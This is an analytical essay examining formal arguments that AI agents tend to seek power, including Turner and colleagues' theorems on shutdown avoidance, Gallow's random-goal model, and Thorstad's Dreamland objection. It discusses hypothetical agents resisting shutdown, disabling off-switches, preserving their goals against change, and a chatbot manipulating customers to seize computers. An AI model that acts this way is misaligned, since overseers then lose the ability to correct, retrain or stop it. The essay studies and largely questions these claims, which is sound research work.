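Turner and colleagues take a reward function and rearrange it, so that the same rewards go to different states. Imagine an agent that can shut down or carry on, and if it carries on can end up in either of two states, A and B. It cares about its average reward in the long run, so what happens on the way doesn't matter to it. If the three end states have the rewards 3, 2 and 1 in some order, there are six possible arrangements:

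| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Carry on to A |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Carry on to A |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Carry on to B |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Carry on to B |

Shutdown is best in two cases and carrying on is best in four. If there were nine end states besides shutdown, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the arrangements.

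The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is its orbit. Turner and colleagues compare the members of an orbit to voters, each of whom votes for the option that does better under its rewards and abstains if there is a tie. A distribution over reward functions, which represents uncertainty about the agent's goal, has an orbit too. If f and g are two quantities that depend on the distribution D, such as the POWER of two states, the definition is:

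f ≥most g if, for every D, the number of members of D's orbit with f > g is at least the number with f < g.

This is weaker than "most" in ordinary English, because an even split is enough. If every state has the same reward, the count is zero on both sides and the condition still holds. (Thorstad uses a strict inequality in his formula, which would make the theorems false in such cases, though he writes "at least as many" in his explanation.) Turner and colleagues add to each theorem that the opposite relation fails if one side has a useful option with no counterpart on the other. That guarantees a strict majority for some distributions, but not for all.

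The definition also counts every arrangement equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Whether such a count can predict a trained system's goals is a separate question.

### The two theorems about options

Turner and colleagues compare two states, s and s′, by what the agent could do from each. Starting from s, each policy gives a list of how much time the agent would spend in each state, with time discounted in the same way as rewards. F(s) is the set of these lists for all policies. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in F(s′) into a list in F(s). This means the agent can do everything from s that it can do from s′, only with different states.

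The first theorem is, roughly, that an agent has more POWER in a state that leaves it more to choose from:

POWER(s) ≥most POWER(s′) for every γ, whenever F(s) contains a copy of F(s′).

The second is about acts. Let F(s, a) be the lists for policies that choose act a in state s, and let P(s, a) be the probability that a is optimal there, given our uncertainty about the reward function. Then keeping options open tends to be optimal:

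If F(s, a) contains a copy of F(s, a′), and the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these two actions in s, then P(s, a) ≥most P(s, a′) for every γ.

The eight-state world described earlier has two rooms and a shutdown state. Each room has a doorway and two corners. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either corner or go back and forth between them. The left-hand room is the same except that the agent can't stay in the upper corner. The right-hand room therefore contains a copy of the left-hand one, plus the option to stay in the upper corner.

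If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of the two rooms, state by state, makes going right better, because the agent can then do on the right whatever made the left attractive. Swapping again restores the original, so no two reward functions turn into the same one. Therefore, at least as many reward functions favor going right as favor going left.

The same argument does not put either room ahead of shutdown, although Thorstad reads the theorem as implying that going left tends to be better than shutting down at any discount rate. An agent that shuts down is in its final state at once, while an agent that enters the room has to pass through the doorway first, so the room contains no exact copy of shutdown. For some reward functions, shutdown even wins the vote. Suppose that one state has a reward of −1 and all the others have 0. Going left is better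 if the bad state is shutdown itself. Shutting down is better if the bad state is the doorway or the lower corner, since any agent in the room has to pass through both. In every other case the two are equally good, so shutdown wins by two votes to one.

### Why far-sighted agents tend to avoid shutdown

The result about shutdown concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, which is the limit as γ approaches 1. A doorway that the agent passes through once no longer matters to them. What matters is the pattern they settle into, which may be staying in one state or going round a cycle. The theorem that Turner and colleagues call their main result compares sets of such patterns:

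Let X and Y be sets of long-run patterns that the agent can reach from s. If X contains a copy of Y, and no other pattern that could be uniquely best shares a state with X or Y, then P(X) ≥most P(Y).

Here P(X) is the probability that some pattern in X gives the highest average reward. A simpler result follows from this. If the agent can settle permanently in at least two states, for any one of them, ending up somewhere else is at least as good for most reward functions. With a third such state, as in the table of six arrangements, the advantage is real for some reward functions, not just a possible tie.

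This applies to every state, not only to shutdown. A robot that can stand still anywhere in a room will usually not stay forever on one particular floor tile, but it may cross that tile on its way to somewhere better. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so if the robot is going to end up anywhere else, it must never enter shutdown. This is the whole argument for shutdown avoidance, and it relies on shutdown being one state among many. Thorstad objects that a programmer could change the count by replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless states.

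Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as an example. They keep the rules of movement but drop the score, so any state of the game can have any reward. When a ghost is about to catch the player from the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most have nothing to do with eating pellets.

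Optimal agents don't always head for the state with the most POWER, because POWER is an average over all goals and an agent only has to achieve its own. Turner and colleagues construct a world where the agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north lets the agent settle into every outcome available from the north-east, plus one more. Yet they calculate that going north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because most goals favour one of the shared outcomes, and going north-east is a more direct way to reach those.

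### Do chance, cycles and reversible acts break the theorems?

All these results assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, knows how likely each act is to lead to each state, and follows an optimal policy. Turner and a co-author later extended the results to some agents that don't optimize perfectly. The original results also assume that the world has a symmetry that makes one set of options contain a copy of another. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries behind the two theorems about options as "hard-to-satisfy", but think their result about long-run patterns applies to many environments that researchers commonly use.

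A critic on an online forum thought that the theorems' conditions were much more restrictive than readers would realize. The critic said the theorems generally don't apply in environments that involve chance, may not apply where the agent can move in cycles, and don't apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action. We can check each claim against the paper.

The theorems do apply to worlds with chance. Turner and colleagues include random transitions in their definition of a world, and the theorems hold in any finite world that meets their conditions. But chance makes the conditions much harder to meet, because the probabilities have to match exactly. If one act leads to two rooms with a probability of one half each, and another leads to two rooms just like them with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, neither set of options contains a copy of the other. The paper acknowledges that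 irregular chance can be a problem, and mentions "almost similar" sets of options as a subject for future work. The reply in the forum discussion was that the theorems should almost hold in worlds that almost have the required symmetry, but it included only a rough sketch of the reasoning.

That reply is plausible in simple cases. Suppose an agent that carries on has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed, which puts it in the shutdown state anyway. It can no longer be certain of reaching A or B, so the result about shutdown doesn't apply. But carrying on to A now has an expected average reward of 0.99 times A's reward plus 0.01 times shutdown's, which is higher than shutdown's reward exactly when A's reward is. The votes are still four to two. The theorems' conditions are therefore sufficient for the tendency but not necessary.

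Cycles are a bigger problem. The theorems can still apply when there are cycles, as in the eight-state world, where both rooms contain one. But a copy has to match cycle for cycle, so a region with a thousand places to settle doesn't contain a copy of a region where the only possibility is a loop of three states. And the result about shutdown requires at least one other state in which the agent can stop. Suppose it can't stop in A or B and has to alternate between them forever. Then the theorem doesn't apply, and the tendency it describes is absent too. With the rewards 3, 2 and 1, shutdown is best in two arrangements, the loop is best in two, and they are equally good in the remaining two. If one state is bad and the others are equally good, shutdown is best in two of the three arrangements, because the bad state is twice as likely to be on the loop.

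The claim about reversible acts is partly right. The theorem about optimal acts requires that the agent can't reach the states beyond a and a′ by any other route. This condition generally fails if the agent can choose a, come back and then choose some third act, but it needn't fail in a world where a and a′ are the only acts. Reversibility doesn't affect the result about shutdown, because that result concerns only where the agent ends up.

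Another result in the paper shows that reversible acts hardly change a far-sighted agent's POWER. If two states can each reach the other in one step for certain, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With a γ of 0.99, that is at most 0.01. So the model's strong conclusions are about acts that the agent can't undo, and we can learn little from it about a far-sighted agent that picks up something it could always put down again or come back for later.

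The critic's complaint therefore seems justified as a warning about examples. For example, Turner and colleagues write that their theorem about options "suggests" that a robot crossing a room won't immediately break a vase, since that would reduce its options. But such a robot can usually reach the same place by several routes, and then the theorem about optimal acts doesn't strictly apply. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a separate argument.

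### From avoiding shutdown to taking resources

Turner and colleagues have proved that in certain worlds keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, and that agents concerned with the long run tend to avoid a permanent shutdown state. In the discussion at the end of their paper, they go beyond these results in two steps.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says that agents that maximize average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could. But its examples contain no people, and shutdown is just a state the agent can enter or avoid. A modeller could add people by writing their behaviour into the rules of the world. If the operators switch the agent off unless it disables the switch, then disabling the switch preserves its options. But if they only switch off agents that misbehave, the agent can preserve its options equally well by behaving. The theorem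 doesn't favour either way of avoiding shutdown.

Extrapolating from their results, they then conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

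Thorstad calls this "premise shifting". The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, while the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. In his view, shutdown avoidance becomes relevant after someone has shown that AI systems will try to disempower humanity. It then helps answer the objection that we could just switch them off, but it gives us no reason to think they will try in the first place.

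Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to say that an agent needs as many resources as possible to keep its options open. But getting rid of humans also closes off options, as Gallow has argued, because it leaves the agent with fewer others to interact with. And an agent that values its options may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe to keep them. The second is to say that the agent seeks POWER, and that power is dangerous. But POWER is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and an agent can want it in order to help humanity or save the whales. He adds that the theorems are even compatible with an agent that shuts itself down because it thinks that would be best.

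I think this criticism is largely correct about the argument for catastrophe, though it is a little unfair to the theorems.

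## Why does a general decision-theoretic model find a weaker tendency?

Turner and colleagues start from worlds with a particular structure, such as one where shutdown is a single end state among many, and ask which acts are best there for most goals. Gallow instead sets how probable each possible goal is and places no restrictions on the decision. He finds that an agent with a randomly chosen goal leans towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or give it more options later. He finds no general leaning towards survival, resources, technology or better reasoning. He concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

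A leaning, in this sense, can be slight. An agent with n acts to choose from leans towards one of them if its chance of choosing that act is greater than 1/n. With a hundred acts, a 2 per cent chance is enough.

### Goals drawn at random

The model begins with a list of all the ways things could turn out, as far as the agent knows. Gallow calls each of these a world, meaning a complete history of everything, not an environment that the agent moves around in. The utility function gives every world a number, including worlds where the agent dies early or never exists. In *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), his draft of the paper, Gallow writes that people can wish they had never been born, and he allows that machines might too.

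He then assigns probabilities to the utility functions. If the orthogonality thesis is true, he thinks, the probabilities shouldn't favour some goals over others. He imposes three conditions:

1. Equal expectations: before we know anything about the agent's goals, we expect every world to have the same utility for it, which he calls μ.
2. Symmetry: a world's utility is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of μ by that amount.
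3. Independence: learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

The appendix adds a technical condition that rules out exact ties. One way to satisfy all the conditions is to draw each world's utility separately from the same bell curve. A random agent is one whose utilities come from a distribution like this.

Several readers of the draft objected to the independence assumption, because an agent will probably value similar worlds similarly. Another critic doubted that the models corresponded to reality. Gallow replied that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked which one people had in mind when they called power-seeking likely. That is a fair question to put to Bostrom, whose thesis doesn't specify a distribution.

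### Small worlds and grand worlds

The results also depend on how much detail a world includes. Gallow distinguishes two kinds of decision, using terms adapted from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small-world decision, two different acts could lead to the same world, which is possible only if the description of the world leaves out which act the agent chose. In a grand-world decision, every world includes the act that led to it, so two acts can never lead to the same world.

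A small-world model of the agent that calculates pi might have just one world where it ends the year with 180 million decimals, however it got them. In a grand-world model, getting them through patient work and getting them by breaking into another computer are different worlds, and the agent may prefer one to the other.

Gallow illustrates the difference with an agent that can either bring about any world it likes for certain or choose an uncertain act that might lead to any of them. In the small-world version, the uncertain act is never better than all the others, because the agent can pick its favourite world. In the grand-world version, getting something by luck and getting it on purpose count as different worlds, so an agent that prefers not to know what the future holds may choose the uncertain act.

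He proves that in any grand-world decision, every act is the single best one for infinitely many utility functions. An act has the highest expected utility, whatever its consequences, under any utility function that assigns one number to every world where the agent performs it and a lower number to every other world.

Gallow thinks real agents face grand-world decisions, because real outcomes include every detail. An agent that loves calculating pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to repurpose humanity's atoms, and he doesn't want a model to rule this out from the start. He points out that many formal studies of instrumental convergence assume small-world decisions, including those by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues.

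He is right that an agent can care about how it gets what it wants. If its only goal is to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping on the way to gather resources would only make you wait longer. But his model does more than allow for such concerns. Because it assumes independence, an agent that wants 180 million decimals is no more likely than any other to be pleased when it gets them by a different route.

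### Why no single act can be a strong favourite

In a one-off decision, a random agent is exactly as likely to prefer act A to act B as to prefer B to A, as long as the two acts have different expected consequences. Gallow proves this for both small and grand worlds.

Suppose μ is 50. Act A always leads to world 1, and act B leads to world 2 with probability 0.6 and world 3 with probability 0.4. An agent that gives the three worlds utilities of 70, 40 and 60 prefers A, because A has an expected utility of 70 and B has 48. Reflecting each utility around 50 gives 30, 60 and 40, and an agent with these utilities prefers B, by 52 to 30. The two agents are equally likely, and every utility function has a mirror image like this, so the two preferences are equally likely too. The argument only requires mirror images to be equally probable, so it would still work if agents tended to value similar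 worlds similarly.

This result limits how strong a tendency can be in a one-off decision. The best act must be better than every alternative, and an act's chance of being better than any given alternative is one half. So no act can have more than a 50 per cent chance of being best, whatever it would achieve.

When there are at least three acts, some can still be likelier than others. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the utilities of all worlds come from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. If P(W) is the probability that an act leads to world W, the standard deviation of the act's expected utility is

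σ × √(the sum of P(W)² over all worlds)

If the outcome is certain, the square root equals 1. It falls to about 0.71 if the act could lead to two equally likely worlds, and to 0.5 if it could lead to four. This is because the expected utility of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and the good ones tend to cancel out the bad ones. An act that leaves less to chance is more likely to have a very high or very low expected utility, so it is more likely to be either the best or the worst act in a grand-world decision.

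The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, the acts have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of being best. Even in an extreme case, where one act has a certain outcome and the other two could each lead to a huge number of worlds, the chances only approach 50 per cent for the certain act and 25 per cent for each of the others.

In summarizing his results, Gallow says all three leanings let us predict the agent's choices with "better than even odds". That can't be right for one-off decisions. The draft's wording, "better than chance", is closer to what he proves.

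He also proves that in a grand-world decision with n acts, a random agent has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act. An act has a one-half chance of beating each of the other n − 1 acts. If it beats some of them, its expected utility is probably high, which makes it more likely to beat the rest, so its chance of beating them all is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This minimum is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four, and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

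The same minimum applies to terrible acts. If an agent had only three options and one was to disempower humanity, at least a quarter of random agents would choose it. A real agent has vastly more options, so the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. But the model isn't reassuring in itself, because how worried it should make us depends on how many acts we list.

### Does power leave less to chance?

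If gaining power made the future more predictable, the tendency to favour certainty would also favour power. Gallow doubts that it generally does. An agent that improves its own reasoning can't easily foresee what it will choose afterwards. If the agent is novel and disruptive, its survival may make the future less predictable than its death would.

One reader of the draft suggested that an agent could make the world more predictable by getting rid of everyone else. Gallow answers that even if a world without humans would be easier to predict, the attempt to create one might not be. People would fight back in ways the agent couldn't foresee, and a plan that depends on their response leaves a lot to chance. He adds that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another and still be unlikely to do it. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000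 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

These are good reasons not to assume that certainty and power go together, but they don't show that one usually occurs without the other. Knowledge and resources can create uncertainty, but they can also make an agent's later plans more reliable, and Gallow doesn't weigh these effects against each other.

### Two ways to choose in several steps

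Most of the means on Bostrom's list are useful because of what an agent can do with them later. To represent this, a model must include decisions with several steps, and philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make those. Gallow considers two views, which he explains using an agent that wants only paperclips.

Some people who never make mistakes have predicted whether the agent will hand over one paperclip at the end of a game. If they predicted that it will, they have already given it 100 paperclips. Before deciding, the agent can pay them 90 paperclips not to reveal their prediction. Suppose that at each step it does whatever it would be happiest to learn that it does. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it already has the 100. If it does know, it would learn nothing new by handing over the paperclip and would have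 one fewer, so it refuses.

A resolute agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best. It keeps the 90 paperclips, hands over the one and ends up with 99. A sophisticated agent first works out what it will want to do later and treats that as fixed. It foresees that it would refuse once it knew the prediction, and that the predictors would therefore have given it nothing. So it gives up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, hands over the one and ends up with 9. An agent that can bind its future self behaves like a resolute one.

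For a resolute agent, choosing a whole plan is a one-off decision, so all the earlier results apply to plans. Of any two plans, each is equally likely to be preferred to the other, but a plan that leaves less to chance is more likely to be preferred to all the rest.

### Ten prizes on ten days

A tendency towards having more choices now appears, and it can be very strong. In Gallow's example, an agent is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and the agent must take the last one if it gets that far, it has ten possible plans, one for each prize. No outcome depends on chance, and the utilities are all drawn from the same bell curve.

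Each of the ten plans has a 10 per cent chance of being best, and in any pair, each plan is equally likely to be preferred to the other. But nine of the ten begin with waiting, so waiting on the first day is best in 90 per cent of cases. The 50 per cent limit applies to individual plans, so the probability that an act shared by many plans is best can exceed it.

A sophisticated agent reaches the same result differently, by comparing the first prize with the best of the nine later ones. The first prize has an even chance of beating any particular later prize, but only a one-in-ten chance of beating all nine. The two kinds of agent are equally likely to wait in this game because the agent's desires stay the same and nothing surprises it. Gallow says there is no reason to expect this in general.

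### Keeping one's desires

The same reasoning gives some support to Bostrom's claim about goal preservation. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. If it cares only about which of the two it gets, changing its desires can't help. Half the time it prefers b, so it has a reason to keep its present desires. The rest of the time it prefers a and is indifferent between keeping its desires and changing them.

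If the agent might also care about whether its desires change, it could end up in one of three worlds: it keeps its desires and gets a, it keeps them and gets b, or it changes them and gets a. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of the first two. If the three utilities come from the same distribution, one of the first two has the highest utility in two-thirds of cases. Gallow says only that the chance is above 50 per cent, and expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions.

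The tendency to avoid changes to one's desires doesn't hold in every case. In one of Gallow's counterexamples, an agent wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pushing either button makes it want only to push the other one. The agent can't pursue its goal without changing it. Gallow also told a reader that not wanting one's desires to change differs from wanting to go on having them. An agent that dies no longer has its desires but hasn't changed them, so even this tendency isn't a tendency towards survival.

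*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* rejects goal preservation on other grounds, arguing that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Gallow's agent judges a change of goals before making it, by the desires it has at that moment, which are about the whole of history. The disagreement is therefore about what instrumental rationality requires, and Gallow's calculation can't settle it.

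### When more choices mean risking death

An agent that leans towards having more choices doesn't necessarily lean towards staying alive, even though death would leave it with none. Gallow uses Russian roulette to show this. An agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again, so only playing can give it more choices.

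Suppose there are at most ten rounds of roulette. The agent can plan to stop before any one of them or to play them all, so it has eleven possible plans, ten of which begin by playing. If a resolute agent were equally likely to choose any of these plans, it would play the first round about 91 per cent of the time. If it planned to play all ten rounds, it would have about an 84 per cent chance of dying, so playing makes more choices possible later but doesn't guarantee that the agent will have them. Gallow says that a sophisticated agent would be more likely than a resolute one to take the safe option at the start, but would still lean towards playing.

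The case shows that the two leanings can conflict, but it is unusual in two ways. First, the safe option ends the game, while in real life an agent that stays safe usually has many choices afterwards. Second, each way of surviving counts as a separate world with its own utility. If random agents cared only about whether they lived or died, half would want to live and would take the safe option immediately. The other half would play, so there would be no overall leaning towards roulette.

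### Whole plans and first acts

*All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies* includes part of a debate about the draft on the online forum LessWrong. The main objection, from a commenter named Jeremy Gillen, was that none of the models contained acts like the ones on Bostrom's list. In his view, instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position to pursue one's goals later, so a model of one-off decisions is irrelevant to it.

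Gillen suggested a model with a million steps, where the state of the world is a list of a thousand numbers. Ordinary actions change the numbers slightly. Other actions represent gathering resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent, and they give the agent more control over the numbers later. It seemed clear to him that most random agents would gain control first and use it later.

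Gallow replied that he had wanted to prove things about every decision rather than about one model, and that he had started with one-off decisions because they were easier. He wasn't at all confident about what random agents would do in Gillen's model, because two biases would have opposite effects and he had no idea which would be stronger. If an early act gives the agent more choices later, more plans begin with that act, so the agent is more likely to choose it. But those plans may leave more to chance, which makes the agent less likely to choose them.

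This caution is reasonable, because we can't predict the first act just by counting the plans it leads to. Suppose one first act leads to ten plans with certain outcomes, and another leads to a thousand plans that could each lead to any of ten worlds with equal probability. If all the worlds are different and their utilities come from the same bell curve, the best plan is among the ten about 80 per cent of the time. But if each of the thousand plans could lead to only two worlds, the best plan is among the thousand nearly 90 per cent of the time.

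Gillen's second comment was about how to interpret the result that a random agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. He compared a plan of a million small edits with a plan that improves technology once and then makes 999,999 larger edits. Equal odds between these two plans don't determine how most of the best plans begin, so almost all of the best plans could still begin by improving technology, just as 90 per cent of the best plans in the game with ten prizes begin by waiting.

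Gillen is right about this, and Gallow's own treatment of the prizes relies on the same distinction. But Gallow seems to overlook it elsewhere. When another reader asked whether nearly every goal would give an agent a reason to survive, Gallow answered that an agent is just as likely to prefer any plan involving self-preservation to any other plan as the reverse. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question, because there may be far more good plans that involve surviving than good plans that don't.

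However, Gillen's example depends completely on the distribution of goals, not just "a little", as he admitted. To exclude both of Gallow's biases, he proposed that the agent should know exactly what each act does, and that improving technology should make each edit ten times as large without changing the number of later acts. But if every complete history has its own independent utility, as Gallow assumes, improving technology has no advantage, because every first act leads to the same number of histories and the best history is equally likely to begin with any of them. Larger edits help only if the agent cares about where the numbers end up and likes similar results to a similar degree.

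For example, suppose an agent can walk up to 10 kilometres along a road in a day, or spend the first hour repairing a bicycle and then ride up to 90. If it wants to get as close as possible to a random point on that 90-kilometre stretch, repairing the bicycle first is better for the eight-ninths of points beyond walking distance. But if how much it values each possible history of its day is unrelated to how much it values the others, and the bicycle doesn't increase the number of possible histories, then being able to travel further gives it no reason to start with the repair.

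Gallow has shown that random goals and rational choice don't by themselves produce a tendency to seek power. The tendency has to come from the structure of the decision or from a pattern in what agents value. Gillen has shown that we can't rule out the tendency by comparing plans in pairs, but he hasn't shown that it follows without such a pattern.

Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false" because, for most of the means on Bostrom's list, there are *some* decisions in which a random agent is no more likely to pursue them than not. Bostrom claimed only that these means are useful in a wide range of situations, which allows many exceptions. To refute him, Gallow would need to show that the exceptions are common among the decisions a superintelligence would face, but he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. His results justify calling the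 thesis unproven, but not mostly false.

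## Does the result depend on how outcomes are described?

Before we can say what most goals favour, we have to decide what the goals are about. An agent that calculates pi might care only about how many decimals it has at the end, or also about which computer produced them, or even about the order in which it did everything. Turner and colleagues count goals that assign a reward to each state of a small world, while Gallow draws a separate utility for each complete history. What counts as a different outcome affects how many goals favour each option, and this can reverse the result.

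### Dreamland

Thorstad demonstrates the problem by changing one detail of the eight-state world, where an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down permanently. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can go from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

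If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem about options then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as good as entering either room for most reward functions. Three states in Dreamland are enough if the agent can also stay where it is, because they can correspond to a room's doorway and its two corners.

The more states Dreamland contains, the more often the end state with the highest reward is in it. When a far-sighted agent could choose between shutdown and two other end states, shutdown was best in two of the six arrangements of the rewards. If eight dream states replaced shutdown, there would be ten end states, and the one with the highest reward would be in Dreamland in 80 per cent of arrangements.

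Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would settle in Dreamland, but then people could remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second answer, but he says defenders who give it abandon the counting argument. If agents would treat a large network of states much as they treat a single shutdown state, we can't infer much about their behaviour from a modeller's choice to draw shutdown as a single state.

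The first answer gives people less protection than Thorstad suggests. Nobody can interrupt his Dreamland, but a real one would run on a computer that people could switch off. An agent that wanted to keep choosing among its dreams would have the usual reason to stop people from doing so. The agent would also be useless to whoever had paid for it, so its developers would probably train it to do something else.

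The second answer seems right, but it requires defenders to count outcomes that the agent's goals might distinguish, rather than states, and to show that an agent that keeps running can bring about more of them. That is plausible for many goals. But shutdown also counts as more than one outcome by this standard. The calculator of pi could shut down after producing 100 million decimals or after 180 million, and these are different outcomes if it cares about the total. It might even get everything it wants before letting people switch it off.

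### Does the agent's design settle the matter?

In *MDPs are not subjective* (MDPs are Markov decision processes), Turner argues that his counts don't depend on arbitrary descriptions. He returns to the example of Pac-Man and the ghost. The people who build an agent decide what it observes, such as the images on the game's screen, and which signals it can send. The rules of the game then determine how the states are connected. Turner considers someone who claims that the "game over" state is actually 5 googolplex different states, and that most goals therefore favour dying. He replies that this is a claim about what the agent observes, and that we can check that it is false. He grants that if it were true, and rewards could differ between those states, optimal agents would tend to die immediately.

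On this view, most optimal agents would enter a Dreamland that someone had actually built, but nobody can create one just by describing shutdown differently. This is a good reply to someone who invents extra states for a system whose design we know.

In a comment on another copy of the essay, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one reader objected that Turner had only moved the subjective choice to the agent's inputs and outputs. For example, a designer could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and living happily ever after. Survival would then offer no more options than death. The reader thought a description this crude would make the agent play badly, while one with too much useless detail would be hard to work with. Perhaps, then, most sensible descriptions would lead to similar results. Turner replied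 that the choice of inputs is an empirical matter. He found it plausible that the choice would make little difference in practice, but he wasn't yet claiming this.

The result can depend greatly on how outcomes are described. A commenter called ofer described a chatbot that works as a salesperson and whose state consists of all the text so far. If nothing can stop it from writing, every state leads to the same number of new states, and no state has more POWER than any other. Turner agreed that this model contains no instrumental convergence. But ofer thought that a chatbot whose reward is the customer's money might do best by manipulating the customer into starting a process that would take over most of the world's internet-connected computers and prevent interference. Turner answered that this was only one reward function, and that most reward functions over texts don't favour writing one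 thing over another.

The two seem to address different goals. If the chatbot cares only about the text, it has no reason to seek anything outside the conversation. But if it wants money, the relevant outcomes are in the world, where a bank employee might notice the theft and stop the payments. The text is then only its evidence about those outcomes. So we need to know what a system's goals are about as well as what it observes, and we know neither for a superintelligence that nobody has built.

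### Ten moves on a number line

A made-up example, similar to Gillen's but much smaller, shows how much the goals alone can change how often acquiring technology is the better choice. An agent starts at 0 on a number line and has ten moves. It can use all ten to make small edits, each of which changes its position by −1, 0 or +1. Or it can use the first move to acquire technology and then make nine large edits of −10, 0 or +10. It knows exactly what each move will do.

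| What the goal is about | Technology better | Small edits better | Equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole history, with independent utilities | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| The end position, with independent utilities | 16 of 37 | 18 of 37 | 3 of 37 |
| Ending near a target between −100 and 100 | 170 of 201 | 18 of 201 | 13 of 201 |
| Ending near a target between −10 and 10 | 0 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 3 of 21 |

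In the first row, every possible sequence of moves has its own random utility. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of small edits and 3⁹ = 19,683 that begin with technology, so the best sequence begins with technology in 25 per cent of cases. Each of the three small edits is also the best first move in 25 per cent of cases, so the agent does not favour technology, even though technology would let it travel nine times as far.

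In the second row, only the end position matters. Small edits can take the agent to any of the 21 positions from −10 to 10. Technology can take it farther, but only to the 19 multiples of ten from −90 to 90. Three positions (−10, 0 and 10) can be reached either way, so there are 37 in total. If their utilities are independent, the agent needs technology to reach the best position in 16 cases out of 37 and needs small edits in 18.

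We can't say which choice gives the agent more power without knowing more about what the agent wants, because each choice makes some positions available that the other doesn't. Tarsney (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using a general decision-theoretic framework. He finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he thinks the claim may have limited predictive use, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

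The last two rows give the agent a familiar kind of goal, to end as close as possible to a target. Technology is strictly better for 170 of the 201 whole-number targets from −100 to 100. It is never strictly better for targets from −10 to 10, since small edits can reach all of those exactly. If the targets range from −24 to 24, each choice is strictly better for 18 targets, and the two are equally good for the other 13.

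### Goals about everything that happens

Turner found a similar dependence when he extended his theorems to other kinds of goals. In a small version of one of his examples, an agent looks at a picture of four pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it stays alive.

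Suppose the agent's goals are about the whole sequence of pictures. Death leads to one sequence, while survival leaves 4⁴⁹ to choose from, or about 3 × 10²⁹. If there are no ties, survival is better in almost every rearrangement of the utilities. If only the final picture matters, a survivor has at most 16 to choose from, so death is still best in at least one arrangement out of 17. But if the goals can also be about the agent's own acts, the tendency to favor survival disappears. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip at each step, although its choices no longer affect the picture, so there are as many histories after death as after survival.

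This result can look like a trick, and ofer used a related example to argue that something had gone wrong. Suppose a student writes down everything she does in a blog that nobody reads. If we include the blog in the state description, each sequence of acts leads to a different state, and all states can have the same POWER. But an unread blog surely can't change what most goals give an agent reason to do.

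Turner answered that the original goals still favour the same acts, because they don't mention the blog. The tendency disappears only if we draw new goals that can give every possible version of the blog an unrelated value. He expected the goals that people might give an AI system to have much more structure than this. The answer seems right, and it shows that a count of goals depends both on which details exist and on how likely we think agents are to care about each one.

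A more complete physical description therefore doesn't necessarily give a more reliable count. As ofer pointed out, if the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present lets us work out everything the agent has done, unless two acts would have exactly the same effect. A full list of where every atom is would then work like the blog. If we gave each such list an independent utility, we would no longer find a tendency to avoid death, even if most realistic goals supported it.

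A more basic problem is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Gallow's way of making any act the best one works just as well for a robot that only twitches. So learning that a superintelligence maximizes *some* utility function over histories wouldn't tell us whether it will seek power. The argument for catastrophe needs a further claim about the kinds of goals the superintelligence will have.

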